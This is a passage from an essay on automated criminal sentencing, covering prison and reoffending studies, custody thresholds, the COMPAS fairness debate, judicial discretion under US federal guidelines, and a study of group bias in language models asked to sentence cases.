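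Humphries and colleagues studied 183,381 felony cases in Virginia and distinguished three outcomes: dismissal, conviction without custody, and custody. Compared with conviction without custody, custody reduced new felony charges by about 10 percentage points in the first year, and they found no effect after that. Over the full seven years, the estimated reduction was 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 19-point reduction to a 5-point increase. The study had too few people with earlier felonies to determine whether custody affected them differently, so its results neither support nor contradict the Chicago finding.

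In the same study, conviction without custody raised the chance of a new charge over seven years by about 24 percentage points compared with dismissal, with a plausible range of 5 to 43. A criminal record may push people towards crime by making it harder to find work. It may also lead prosecutors and judges to treat the same behaviour more severely. The effect was proportionally larger for new convictions and new custodial sentences than for new charges, which slightly favours the second explanation, since those outcomes depend on more official decisions. Both mechanisms increase recorded recidivism, so a program designed to minimise it could not distinguish them and would attribute a prosecutor's greater severity to the offender.

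The wider literature mostly finds that custody has little lasting benefit. *Custodial Sanctions and Reoffending* pools 116 studies and concludes that, compared with sentences such as probation, custody has no effect on reoffending or slightly increases it. The College of Policing's *Imprisonment and other custodial sanctions* summarises that review for British police and reports that it found no conditions in which custody reduced reoffending.

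Individual studies vary more than this suggests. Jordan and colleagues cite research from Norway in which prison cut five-year recidivism by roughly 30 percentage points, and research from Texas in which it raised reoffending in the long term. Most studies that find a reduction come from places where prisons emphasise rehabilitation, so what happens inside the prison may matter more than the length of the stay. Some research on sentence length also shows a benefit. In North Carolina, a year in prison reduced arrests over five years by 6.7 points, but had no effect on reoffending more than three years after sentencing.

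For most people on the borderline of custody, prison postpones offending but probably does not reduce it much over the long run. The follow-up period is therefore part of the objective function. In Virginia, minimising new charges over one year would favour custody, whereas minimising them over seven years would favour it much less.

Automation could also make this evidence harder to collect. The method works because judges disagree about marginal cases. If a program gave every such defendant the same sentence, researchers could no longer compare outcomes to estimate the effect of prison. Courts could preserve some variation by randomising sentences within narrow limits, but defendants given longer terms would reasonably object that chance had decided part of their sentence.

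### How the costs of error set the threshold for custody

A program that forecasts reoffending still needs a rule for when to use custody. Baumann describes the simplest kind, which is to act whenever the prediction exceeds a fixed threshold. The best threshold depends on how bad each type of mistake is.

Let *p* be the chance that a man will reoffend if the court leaves him free. Let *F* be the cost of a false positive (confining someone who would not have reoffended) and *N* the cost of a false negative (releasing someone who does). Confining him is a mistake only if he would have stayed out of trouble, so its expected cost is *(1 − p) × F*. The expected cost of releasing him is *p × N*. Confinement costs less if

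*p × N > (1 − p) × F*

which rearranges to

*p > F ÷ (F + N)*.

The threshold is therefore the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the costs of both errors. The table applies this threshold to A, whose risk is 50%, and B, whose risk is 20%.

| Cost of a false negative compared with a false positive | Threshold | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third as much | 75% | Released | Released |
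| Three times as much | 25% | Confined | Released |
| Five times as much | 16.7% | Confined | Confined |

Better forecasts could not determine which row is right. A court that picks a threshold has chosen how to weigh the two kinds of error against each other, even if it never discusses the choice. If it confines everyone whose risk is above 10%, it acts as if releasing one man who reoffends is as bad as needlessly confining nine who would not. That ratio might be defensible for rape, but few people would accept it for shoplifting, and a single score for "any rearrest" puts both offences in the same category.

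Public pressure will usually favour lower thresholds for imprisonment, because the two errors are not equally visible. When a court releases a man who then burgles a house, there is a victim and perhaps a newspaper story. A man imprisoned needlessly cannot prove that he would not have reoffended, because nobody can observe what he would have done if released.

The formula also rests on two assumptions that favour custody. The first is that confining a man who would have reoffended does no harm, although he loses his liberty too, and many philosophers deny that a forecast can justify taking it. The second is that prison prevents all the harm he would have done. If prison prevents only a share *e* of it, the threshold becomes *F ÷ (F + e × N)*. Suppose a false negative is three times as bad as a false positive, and prison prevents a fifth of the harm because most of the offending merely happens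 later. The threshold then rises from 25% to 62.5%, and the court should release A as well as B.

Finally, *p* should be the chance of reoffending, but the tools estimate the chance of rearrest. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Of the two men who each committed four burglaries, the court would confine only the one from the heavily policed district, whose chance of arrest was 59%.

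### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

The best-known argument over risk scores began in 2016 and concerned COMPAS, the tool in Paul Zilly's case. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the method paper for ProPublica's investigation, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County with whether they reoffended over the next two years. The tool's forecasts of recidivism were right 61% of the time, but the errors differed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk.

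COMPAS does not use race as an input, and its developer, equivant (formerly Northpointe), rejected the charge of bias. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* argued that the journalists had ignored the groups' different base rates, the share of each group that reoffends. By the developer's preferred test, predictive parity, a "high risk" label is fair if the Black and white defendants who receive it reoffend at about the same rate. The tool was also about equally accurate for both groups. SADO, Michigan's public defender office for appeals, lists ProPublica's accuracy figures as 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants.

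The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why both sides' figures could be correct. A hypothetical tool labels people high-risk or low-risk. In each of two groups, police rearrest 60% of the people labelled high-risk and 20% of those labelled low-risk. The groups differ only in their overall rearrest rates, which are 50% for the first and 40% for the second.

| | First group (1,000 people) | Second group (1,000 people) |
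|---|---|---|
| High-risk label | 750, of whom 450 rearrested | 500, of whom 300 rearrested |
| Low-risk label | 250, of whom 50 rearrested | 500, of whom 100 rearrested |
| False positive rate | 300 of 500, or 60% | 200 of 600, or 33% |
| False negative rate | 50 of 500, or 10% | 100 of 400, or 25% |

The labels pass the developer's test exactly and fail ProPublica's badly. This is no accident of the numbers. Let *b* be a group's base rate, *v* the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend, and *m* the false negative rate. Then

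*false positive rate = b ÷ (1 − b) × (1 − v) ÷ v × (1 − m)*.

If *v* and *m* are the same for both groups but *b* differs, the false positive rates must also differ, except in extreme cases such as a tool whose high-risk labels are never wrong. Better software cannot remove this conflict, so whoever commissions a tool has to decide which kind of equality matters more.

A designer could make the false positive rates match by relabelling 333 randomly chosen high-risk people in the first group as low risk. This would lower the first group's rate to 33%, the same as the second group's. But police would rearrest 200 of the relabelled people, so the first group's false negative rate would rise from 10% to 50%. A low-risk label would then mean a 43% chance of rearrest in the first group and 20% in the second, so a judge would need to know a defendant's group to interpret the label.

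### Accuracy, age and simple rules

The argument about race drew attention to how little COMPAS added. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that COMPAS was about 65% accurate, roughly as accurate as people with no expertise in criminal justice. A model that used only a person's age and number of earlier convictions did as well as COMPAS, whose questionnaire covers 137 items.

An accuracy of 65% is only slightly better than the result of predicting that nobody will reoffend, which would be right 63.8% of the time at the corrected recidivism rate of 36.2%. That prediction would be useless to a court because it misses every reoffender, whereas COMPAS can at least rank people better than chance. A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor reason to trust a tool.

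Age also complicates the finding about race. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, showed that a model based on age alone was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. If one group is younger on average, any rule that treats young people as risky will label a larger share of that group as high risk.

ProPublica had also claimed that Black defendants got higher scores even after adjusting for age, sex and criminal history. It assumed that each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. Rudin and colleagues estimated that each year lowers the raw score by about 0.056 up to age 33, 0.032 from 33 to 50, and 0.021 after that. Once they allowed for these differences, they found that the score did not necessarily depend on race. They couldn't confirm their reconstruction of the formula, because it is secret. They also found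 many people with long criminal histories and low scores, and couldn't tell whether the low scores were errors.

Wang and colleagues later built models simple enough for people to read, some of which fit in a one-page table. The models predicted six types of crime over six months and two years, and several were more accurate than COMPAS. In tests using data from Florida and Kentucky, models trained on data from one place performed worse in the other. This makes sense if local policing affects the records as much as local behaviour does. A simple model would at least let A see how many points his age had added, but it would still forecast the same proxy.

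### Whether fairness has to cost accuracy

Some critics of fairness rules argue that equalising error rates means giving up some public safety. The 200 people in the invented example who were labelled low-risk and then rearrested appear to prove it.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reply that the critics mismeasure this cost by counting lost accuracy in predicting rearrests, because police may arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct. If 50 of those 200 arrests were for conduct the police would have ignored in the second group's districts, the equal rule missed 150 offenders of the kind it was supposed to find, not 200. A rule might even predict violence better despite being less accurate about arrests.

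The paper supports this with a new analysis of ProPublica's data. To estimate the effect of race on the scores, it compares Black defendants with others who had similar characteristics, using three methods: reweighting the sample, matching similar people, and a machine-learning method called a causal forest. Depending on the method, Black defendants' scores were 12% to 19% higher than those of otherwise similar people. For Hispanic defendants the gap was 5% to 9%. The paper also reports that common prediction models made the bias in the data worse.

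This is stronger evidence than a plain comparison of error rates, but the analysis can adjust only for factors recorded in the data. Rudin and colleagues had none of the answers to the 22 COMPAS questions on work, education and substance abuse, even after adding probation records to ProPublica's data. If those answers differ between groups, some of the gap may come from them and not directly from race. That would change the remedy, because a designer could remove the questions responsible. It would not make the scores fair, since a question about how hard it is to find a job may penalise people for discrimination by employers.

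Cofone and Khern-am-nuai point out that no reliable data exists on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. As they partly acknowledge, this also limits the argument about public safety, because nobody can show that equal error rates reduce safety as much as the critics say, or that they don't reduce it at all. The effect on safety probably varies by offence. Policing strongly influences who gets arrested for drug possession, but has much less influence on who gets arrested for murder, so a designer could reduce the problem with arrest data by forecasting only serious violence.

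A fairness rule can also hurt the people it is meant to help. Baumann found cases in which fairness constraints left some subgroups significantly worse off. For example, if a court equalised false positive rates by confining more people in the second group, nobody in the first group would spend less time confined.

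## Removing discretion: consistency, bias and where the choices go

Unlike judges, a sentencing program applies the same calculation to every defendant, whatever quantity it optimises. This consistency is the main attraction for many supporters of automation, and people can want it even if they disagree about the purpose of punishment.

### Discretion and the faults people find in it

People who criticise discretion, the judge's power to choose among permitted sentences, are often objecting to arbitrariness, error or leniency, which are different things.

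A sentence is arbitrary if nothing relevant about the case explains it, for example if it depends on which judge was free. A judge who gives A less time than B because A is younger is using discretion, but not arbitrarily. Error is the difference between the sentence a court gives and the one it ought to give. A court without discretion can still make errors, for instance if the law requires ten years for a crime that deserves two. Discretion allows severity as well as leniency. Paul Zilly's judge, for example, rejected the sentence both sides had agreed on and gave him a harsher one.

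Sentencing error across many cases has two parts, noise and systematic error. Noise is unwanted variation in the sentences that different judges, or the same judge at different times, would give for the same case. Systematic error is the difference between the average sentence and the sentence that courts ought to give. If an offender deserves 24 months, and half the judges would give him 18 and the other half 30, there is noise but no systematic error. If every judge would give him 30, there is a systematic error of six months and no noise.

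Disparity means different sentences for offenders who do not differ in any relevant respect, so measuring it requires a view of what is relevant. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, avoid having to settle that question by counting only the variation that depends on which judge decides the case. For example, American courts gave different sentences for equal amounts of crack and powder cocaine. That difference may have been unjust, but it would not count as disparity between judges if every judge applied it.

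### The argument from consistency

The argument for removing discretion has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Courts ought to treat like cases alike.
2. Judges with discretion do not treat like cases alike.
3. A fixed procedure does.
4. So a fixed procedure should decide sentences.

Marvin Frankel, a federal judge in New York, made the first two points famous in 1973, when he called judges' sentencing powers "terrifying and intolerable" in a society devoted to the rule of law.

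The conclusion does not follow as stated, because the premises give only one reason to prefer a fixed procedure and there may be better reasons against it. Thomsen therefore adds "all else equal" to his own conclusion. He also relies on accuracy where Frankel relied on consistency. He argues that courts have a moral reason to use whichever method comes closest to the just sentence. Accuracy is a safer starting point, since a procedure that gave every offender life imprisonment would be perfectly consistent without being accurate.

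The third premise is also weaker than it looks. A fixed procedure gives the same output for the same inputs, but it treats like cases alike only if those inputs describe the cases correctly.

### How much judges differ

The evidence for the second premise comes from two kinds of study. In the simpler kind, many judges sentence the same offender on paper. Frankel helped to organise the best-known exercise, which reported in 1974. According to Anderson and colleagues, the organisers posted identical files to 50 federal judges in and around New York. In one case the sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. The spread was not due to a few eccentric judges, and more experienced judges gave sentences no closer to those of their colleagues.

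Exercises of this kind probably exaggerate the noise. The judges never saw a defendant or heard a lawyer, and they may have taken less care than they would when sentencing a real person. They also made different assumptions about parole. A judge who expected prisoners to serve a third of their term might have written down nine years to achieve three, while a colleague who wanted the same result but ignored parole would have written down three. A later reanalysis attributed much of the apparent disagreement to such assumptions.

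The other kind of study uses real sentences from courts that assign cases to judges at random, as some of the research on prison and reoffending does, so a lasting gap between two judges' averages reflects the judges. Anderson and colleagues express the gap as a share of the court's average sentence:

*D = (H − L) ÷ M*

*H* is the harsher judge's average, *L* the more lenient judge's and *M* the whole court's. If the two judges average 33 and 27 months and the court averages 30, *D* is 6 ÷ 30, or 20%. Even two judges who sentence identically would have somewhat different averages by chance, because each hears a limited number of cases. The researchers therefore used a statistical model to separate chance from real differences.

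Judges' average sentences understate how much they disagree. Suppose one judge gives thieves 6 months and robbers 48, while another gives thieves 18 and robbers 36. If each hears equal numbers of thieves and robbers, both average 27 months and *D* is zero, although they disagree by a year in every case. The true amount of noise therefore probably lies between the figures from real caseloads and those from the paper exercises.

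There is good evidence from more than one court and period that judges treat like cases differently, though the extent of the disparity is uncertain. Ryberg (2023), in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, cites research from Nebraska in which one judge gave drug offenders sentences twice as long as a colleague did in similar cases, as well as studies from Massachusetts, California and Australia.

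### From consistency to justice

A procedure can remove noise from sentencing and still increase bias. Suppose a burglary deserves 12 months, but half the judges in a court would give 8 months and half would give 20. Their average sentence is 14 months, which is 2 months too long. A machine that gives everyone 18 months removes the variation between judges, but every sentence is 6 months too long.

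| | Judges | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Average sentence, in months | 14 | 18 |
| Systematic error | 2 | 6 |
| Noise (standard deviation) | 6 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 40 | 36 |
| Average error, ignoring direction | 6 | 6 |

Mean squared error is the average of the squared errors. It equals the square of the systematic error plus the square of the noise, where noise is measured by the standard deviation. For the judges this is 2² + 6², or 40, and for the machine it is 6² + 0², or 36. The machine is better on this measure, but its sentences are six months too long on average, compared with two months for the judges. Over 1,000 burglars, the judges would impose 2,000 more months in total than the burglars deserve, and the machine would impose 6,000.

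The machine does better only because the errors are squared. If every month of error counts equally, the judges and the machine tie at six months. If a month too many is even slightly worse than a month too few, the judges do better.

Squaring the errors treats eight undeserved months for one man as worse than one undeserved month for each of eight men. Ryberg finds it hard to see how anyone could defend that view for excessive punishment, and says that to his knowledge nobody has. Thomsen believes that many theories treat large errors as disproportionately bad. His position has some merit, because a man might keep his job and his flat through one extra month in prison but not through eight. Even so, a court that adopted the machine because of its low squared error would be relying on a disputed moral claim, and many of the people reading the score would not know it.

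Ryberg's main argument is more general and concerns programs that pull sentences for the same crime closer to an average that is itself too high. Suppose two men each deserve 12 months, and their judges would give them 20 and 28. If the program gives both men 24, one sentence falls by four months and the other rises by four, so their combined excess stays at 24 months. But if the judges err in both directions, giving 8 and 20 months when both men deserve 12, moving each sentence to 14 reduces the combined error from 12 months to 4. Whether more consistency reduces injustice therefore depends on where the just sentence lies, and most penal theorists think it lies below what courts now give.

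A defender of consistency could reply that equal treatment matters for its own sake, even when the equal sentences are too long. Ryberg asks how much it matters compared with getting the length right. If equality always came first, a court that had given one petty thief 20 years would have to give the next one 20 years too. Always putting the right length first would justify any increase in variation between sentences for a tiny improvement in the average. The sensible course is to weigh the two against each other, but Ryberg knows of nobody who has worked out how.

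The argument for consistency still holds in one case, when a program narrows the spread of sentences without raising the average. Anyone who gives equality any weight would then have a reason to favour the program, although a defendant who gets 24 months instead of 20 may see no benefit in it.

More consistent sentencing may also have practical benefits. Unequal sentences can reduce respect for the courts, though Ryberg points out that this will happen only if people notice them, and variation with no obvious pattern is hard to notice. Prisoners are better placed than most to notice it. James Bennett, a former director of the Federal Bureau of Prisons whom Anderson and colleagues quote, believed that unequal sentences were a major cause of prison riots.

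### The US federal guidelines

The United States tried to restrict judges' discretion on a large scale with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, whose main sponsors were the liberal senator Edward Kennedy and the conservative senator Strom Thurmond. Liberals wanted equal treatment, and conservatives also thought judges were too lenient. The Act created the U.S. Sentencing Commission to write binding guidelines.

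Donohue calls the result an algorithm written by committees. The Commission was supposed to consider retribution, deterrence, incapacitation and rehabilitation, and in 1986 it set up two committees to write drafts. The Crime Control committee, under the economist Michael Block, tried to build a system around incapacitation and deterrence. It had data on much of the federal system, but the task was too large for its methods and timetable, and it never produced a workable draft.

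The Just Deserts committee, under the retributivist Paul Robinson, tried to list and quantify every harm an offence could cause. Under one proposal, courts would take the fourth root of the value of damaged property, so $10,000 of damage would count as 10 and $160,000 as 20. Other commissioners thought the draft unworkable. Robinson remarked at their first meeting that the government had a Department of Justice and not a "Department of Maximizing Social Utility", and Block replied that their Act was part of a crime control law.

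The final guidelines, which took effect in November 1987, had a similar structure to Robinson's draft but were less ambitious and drew more on data about past sentences. They centred on the grid of offence seriousness and criminal record described earlier, which had 258 boxes. For longer sentences, the top of the range in each box was only about a quarter above the bottom. Judges could leave the range only if the prosecutor asked for a reduction because the defendant had helped in another case, or if the case had features that the Commission had not adequately considered.

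Sentences came to depend less on which judge imposed them. Anderson and colleagues estimate that the expected gap between two judges' average sentences fell from 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87 to 11%, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback found that the share of variation in sentences explained by the judge's identity fell from 2.32% in 1984–85 to 1.24% in 1994–95. These shares are small because most variation in sentences comes from differences between cases.

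These figures don't measure systematic error. Anderson and colleagues designed their measure so that multiplying every sentence by the same number would leave it unchanged. But their results imply that the average sentence rose from about 29 months (if 4.9 months was 17% of it) to about 35 (if 3.9 months was 11%). The researchers attribute much of the increase in federal severity to the Act's requirements, such as sentences near the maximum for repeat offenders, and to the minimum sentences that Congress was passing at the same time. Anyone who thought sentences were already too long could reasonably say that the reform had reduced noise and increased systematic error.

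As a senior Justice Department official in 1987, Stephen Trott urged the Commission to leave judges very little discretion under the guidelines. By 1994 he was a judge himself, and he wrote to the Commission that "the cure is worse than the disease".

### After Booker

The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *Booker* in 2005 because facts found by a judge alone could raise a defendant's maximum sentence, which violated the right to a jury trial. *Gall* and *Kimbrough* loosened them further in December 2007 by limiting appeal courts' review of sentences and allowing judges to depart from the guidelines because they disagreed with the Commission's policies.

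Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, linked more than 600,000 defendants from 2000 to 2009 to the judges who sentenced them. Before *Booker*, a judge one standard deviation harsher than average gave a defendant 2.6 months more than an average judge would have. After *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, the difference was 5.3 months. If judges' average sentences follow a bell curve, roughly one judge in six is at least one standard deviation harsher than average.

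On the same assumption, two judges chosen at random would have differed by about 2.9 months before *Booker* and 6.0 months after the 2007 decisions. The gap before the guidelines was 4.9 months, so restoring discretion seems to have brought back at least as much disagreement, in months, as the guidelines had removed. The comparison is rough because the studies use different courts and methods. The journal version, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2014), also uses a different sample, of almost 400,000 defendants.

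Ryan Scott's earlier study of ten judges in Boston, summarised by Yang, shows that their sentencing diverged after *Booker*. Some judges went below the guideline range in about 16% of cases both before and after the decision, while others increased their rate to as much as 53%. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the average sentences of the harshest and most lenient judges came to differ by more than two years.

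In a 2010 Commission survey, 75% of trial judges said the advisory guidelines best served the purposes of sentencing, and 3% preferred the earlier mandatory system. This is weak evidence that sentences improved, since people usually prefer having a choice.

### Race and the limits of measuring at the last step

Unlike noise between judges, disparity between racial groups is not random from the defendant's point of view, and the effect of *Booker* on it is disputed. In 2010 the Sentencing Commission reported that the gap between Black and white men's sentences in similar cases had grown from 5.5% just before *Booker* to 23.3%. It later revised the higher figure to 19.5% and called for tighter limits on judges.

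Starr and Rehavi (2013), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, object to how the Commission defined similar cases. It compared people with the same recommended guideline sentence, but that recommendation depends on what the prosecutor charged and which facts the two sides agreed. Suppose police arrest two men, one Black and one white, for the same robbery, and both carried guns. The prosecutor charges only the Black man with a firearms offence that adds five years. If the judge then gives each man the sentence his guideline recommends, the Commission's method would show no disparity.

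Starr and Rehavi therefore linked records from four federal agencies to follow people from arrest to sentence, and compared men arrested for similar offences. In cases other than drugs, child pornography and immigration, Black men's sentences were about 10% longer than those of white men with similar arrests, records and backgrounds. Accounting for charges that carry a mandatory minimum sentence removed between half and all of this gap. Prosecutors were nearly twice as likely to bring such a charge against a Black man. The later *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences* (Rehavi and Starr, 2015) also reports a gap of almost 10%, most of which initial charging decisions can explain.

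Starr and Rehavi tested the effect of *Booker* itself by looking for a sudden change in January 2005. Judges immediately began leaving the guideline range much more often. If they had used this new freedom to favour white defendants, the racial gap should have jumped too. The gap did not jump, and it may have fallen slightly. This method separates *Booker* from other changes much better than comparing one period with another, but it can detect only immediate effects. It also cannot rule out differences between cases that the records omit, so Starr and Rehavi do not claim to have proved discrimination by prosecutors or anyone else.

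Yang's results and theirs are compatible, because judges can disagree with each other more without disagreeing along racial lines. Baron-Evans and Kate Stith go further in defending the advisory system, arguing that more judicial discretion improved racial fairness.

### How the choices moved to prosecutors

The firearms example shows how limiting judges can increase prosecutors' influence. American scholars call this the hydraulic theory of discretion. Stephanos Bibas compared the system to a toothpaste tube, in which squeezing the judge's end pushes discretion towards the prosecutor's.

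Starr and Rehavi point out that prosecutors already had almost unlimited discretion before the guidelines, so the guidelines increased the effect of each choice on the sentence. Suppose a prosecutor can charge a man with either of two offences, one carrying up to ten years and the other up to five. A judge with discretion might give him three years either way. If guidelines require about five years for the more serious charge and two for the less serious one, the prosecutor's choice changes the sentence by about three years.

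Predictable sentences also make prosecutors' threats and promises more credible. A prosecutor can tell the defendant almost exactly what he will gain by pleading guilty and lose by going to trial. Guilty pleas rose from 87% of federal convictions when courts began applying the guidelines fully to 97% in 2004, although other causes may have contributed. In a 1996 survey, about three-quarters of trial judges and chief probation officers said that prosecutors had more influence over sentences than anyone else, including judges.

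The Commission had foreseen part of the problem. Its rules required judges to sentence people for what they had actually done, even if the prosecutor had not charged all of it. But the prosecution and defence usually agreed a statement of facts as part of the plea, and they could leave things out. Judges did not have to accept the statement, but they had little reason to question it and often had no other source of information. In the same survey, only 8% of judges said they looked behind plea agreements somewhat or very frequently, and 25% said they never did.

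### What automated sentencing would leave to people

Power would probably shift in the same way if a program replaced the grid. Thomsen accepts that his machine would not choose the charge. It also could not determine by itself whether a case has mitigating circumstances, so a judge would have to enter that information. He finds this reassuring because people would stay involved. But the people who enter the facts would then determine much of the sentence.

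Under the invented written rules described earlier, B gets 24 months. His lawyer and the prosecutor both know that the word "night" adds four months. If B pleads guilty and the prosecutor agrees to describe the break-in as happening "in the evening", the program gives him 20. Another man who did the same thing but had a less skilful lawyer gets 24.

An audit of the program would find no disparity, because the program gives everyone with the same entries the same sentence. The audit would repeat the mistake Starr and Rehavi found in the Commission's research. To detect the difference between the two burglars, an auditor would have to compare sentences with the evidence police collected at the start.

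Other entries require judgement even when everyone is honest. Somebody must decide whether a push during a theft makes it a robbery, whether a victim's distress counts as serious harm, and whether a young man acted under pressure from an older one. If one court official ticks "serious harm" for most burglaries and another rarely does, sentences will again depend on who handled the case. This inconsistency would be harder to see than it is now, because officials would be answering factual questions rather than openly choosing sentences.

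Courts could limit the problem by having two officials independently enter the facts in a sample of cases and comparing the results. They could also have someone outside the prosecutor's office, with access to the police file, enter the facts. Neither measure would restrict the prosecutor's choice of charge, which is usually settled at the outset. In Starr and Rehavi's data, the most serious charge stayed the same from beginning to end in 85% of cases.

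### The case for keeping discretion

Judges under the binding guidelines complained most that they could not act on facts they could see. Donohue recounts that they could not properly weigh a victim's suffering or the defendant's life as a whole, and that the narrow ranges required prison for all but minor offences. Some cases also involve facts that nobody foresaw, such as a father being forced to commit a burglary by his daughter's kidnappers.

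Even a rule for foreseen facts will cover some cases it shouldn't and miss some it should. The extra four months for burglary at night presumably exist because people are usually at home then and an intruder frightens them. But the rule adds four months for a man who breaks into an empty holiday house at midnight and nothing for one who breaks in at noon and finds a child at home alone. A designer can replace "at night" with "while someone was at home", but then a burglar gets extra time even if the only person there slept through the break-in. Each refinement handles some cases better but adds another entry for people to argue over.

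Thomsen replies that a designer need not list every mitigating circumstance, because the program can have a general entry for them and let a judge say whether any are present.

That reply handles unforeseen facts only by giving discretion back to the judge. Deciding whether the kidnapping counts as mitigation takes judgement, and if the judge can enter only yes or no, the father gets the same reduction as a man who was merely short of money. If the judge can also decide how much the circumstance matters, the judge is choosing the sentence. Thomsen's earlier point that computers weigh many factors better than people do is stronger in ordinary cases, where the factors are familiar. This suggests keeping discretion for unusual cases and restricting it elsewhere, which would work only if judges did not treat too many cases as unusual.

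Discretion can also protect defendants from harsh laws. The earlier objection about penal populism assumed that judges soften the severity politicians demand, but the figures given there did not show who had asked for the reductions. In Commission data that Starr and Rehavi cite for December 2007 to September 2011, about 54% of federal sentences were within the guideline range, and about 27% were below it because the government had asked for a reduction. Judges therefore left the range on their own initiative in at most 19% of cases. They were lenient less often than the total number of departures suggests, and prosecutors accounted for more of the reductions than judges did.

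A program could keep prosecutors' sentence reductions while abolishing judges'. Defendants with nothing to offer the government would then lose the most. A minor drug courier often knows too little to help with another case, whereas the organiser can identify other people involved.

### Testing language models for group bias

Language models, some of the newest candidates to replace judges, are not fixed procedures. They can give different answers to the same question, even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness. Their answers may also depend on details that a written rule would leave out.

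Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, tested 16 models on material from 1,100 Chinese court documents. They changed one detail at a time and asked for a sentence after each change. They varied 65 characteristics that should not affect the sentence, including the defendant's sex and wealth, the judge's age, and whether the court broadcast the trial. For each characteristic, they excluded crimes where it could be legally relevant, such as bribery when testing occupation. This produced 177,100 versions of the facts.

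In the 15 models that the researchers ran at a temperature of zero, changing an irrelevant detail changed the sentence in more than 15% of documents on average. Some of these changes may have been random, so they also checked whether sentences moved consistently in one direction. With 96 comparisons per model and a 10% threshold for significance, about ten would look significant by chance. Fourteen of the 15 models had more significant results than chance could plausibly explain, which establishes that a bias exists but doesn't show that it is large.

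The biases often resembled those that earlier research had found in human courts. When the defendant's sex affected the sentence, women generally got shorter terms, and when household registration did, people from rural areas tended to get longer ones. But some models also responded to sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments rarely mention, so they probably learned part of their bias from other text.

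Models that came closer to the real sentences were more biased. This would be expected if the judges' own biases helped to determine those sentences, and it is another reason not to treat agreement with past courts as a measure of justice. None of the models was close, however, and their sentences differed from the real ones by about 65 months on average. The average percentage error was 219%. Since a sentence can be at most 100% too short, many must have been far longer than the real ones.

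Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason step by step before answering, so the results may not hold for the strongest systems of 2026. Stronger systems may not do better, though, because newer and larger models were no less biased in this sample, and a reasoning model from DeepSeek did not do significantly better. In the study described earlier, language models' sentences varied less than those of 123 retired judges. This does not show that the models were unbiased, because a model that always added three months for rural defendants would have no noise.

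One clear advantage of a sentencing program over a judge is that a court can test it for bias by having it sentence the same man dozens of times with a single detail changed. A judge would remember the previous attempts. The court could run this test before adopting the program, publish the results, and repeat it whenever the supplier changed the model. The test would reveal bias in how the program responds to the facts it receives, but not bias in which facts the police and prosecutors chose to give it.

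## Recommendations that judges may override

A program that fails a test for bias can do less damage if judges are free to reject its sentences. Virginia, China and Malaysia all formally give judges that freedom, and *Judging Risk*, an article on Virginia's courts, notes that American states have made risk assessment tools advisory. How much discretion a judge keeps in practice depends on how much the recommendation influences her view and what consequences she faces for departing from it.

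### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the tendency to settle on a figure too close to one you have already seen. Suppose a judge would have given burglar B 24 months. She sees a recommendation of 30 and gives 27. The strength of the pull is

*a = (final sentence − own view) ÷ (recommendation − own view)*

which here is 3 ÷ 6, or one half. Official statistics would record that she rejected the recommendation, although it added three months to B's sentence. A colleague who had thought 30 months right all along would count as following the recommendation, although it had no effect on him. The share of recommendations that judges follow is therefore a poor measure of influence.

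The same formula gives a rough measure of how much discretion judges keep. Without a recommendation, three judges would sentence B to 18, 24 and 30 months. If the program recommends 24 and *a* is one half for each judge, the sentences become 21, 24 and 27 months, and the gap between the harshest and the most lenient shrinks from 12 months to six. Whether this is a gain or a loss depends on whether the original differences were noise or came from the judges noticing different things that mattered. Some movement toward the recommendation may also be reasonable, since a new judge can learn from it what other courts usually do.

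Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its track record justifies, and so to check it less. Suppose an official enters two earlier convictions for B, who has one, and the program recommends a sentence two months too long. A judge who reads the file will notice the error, but one who assumes the program is right may never open the file. Having judges write down their own sentence before seeing the recommendation, as suggested earlier, would reduce anchoring but would not catch the error if the judge worked from the same faulty summary as the program.

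### The cost of departing

A judge who disagrees with a recommendation must also decide whether departing from it is worth the trouble. She may have to write reasons, and the software may alert her superiors. One side may appeal, and a higher court may overturn her sentence. If she has 30 other cases that week, accepting the recommendation is also quicker than working out a sentence herself.

Because departing from a recommendation takes effort, judges are less likely to correct small errors than large ones. Suppose they depart only when a recommendation is off by more than three months. They will correct one that is six months too long but let one that is two months too long stand. If 1,000 recommendations are each two months too long, the uncorrected errors add up to 2,000 extra months in prison.

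Plea agreements can also make the freedom to override matter less, because the prosecution and defence may settle the sentence before the judge sees the case. In Virginia, a judge who rejects an agreement must hand the case to another judge.

### Virginia's risk scores

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free prison beds, the state set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and its sentencing commission built a risk assessment tool to choose them. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) examined what happened when courts began using the tool statewide in July 2002.

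The tool covered people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud who had no violent convictions and for whom the guidelines recommended jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor added up points for factors such as age, sex, employment and criminal record. If the total fell below a cutoff, the officer ticked a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The alternative was usually probation, or a shorter jail term for someone who would otherwise go to prison.

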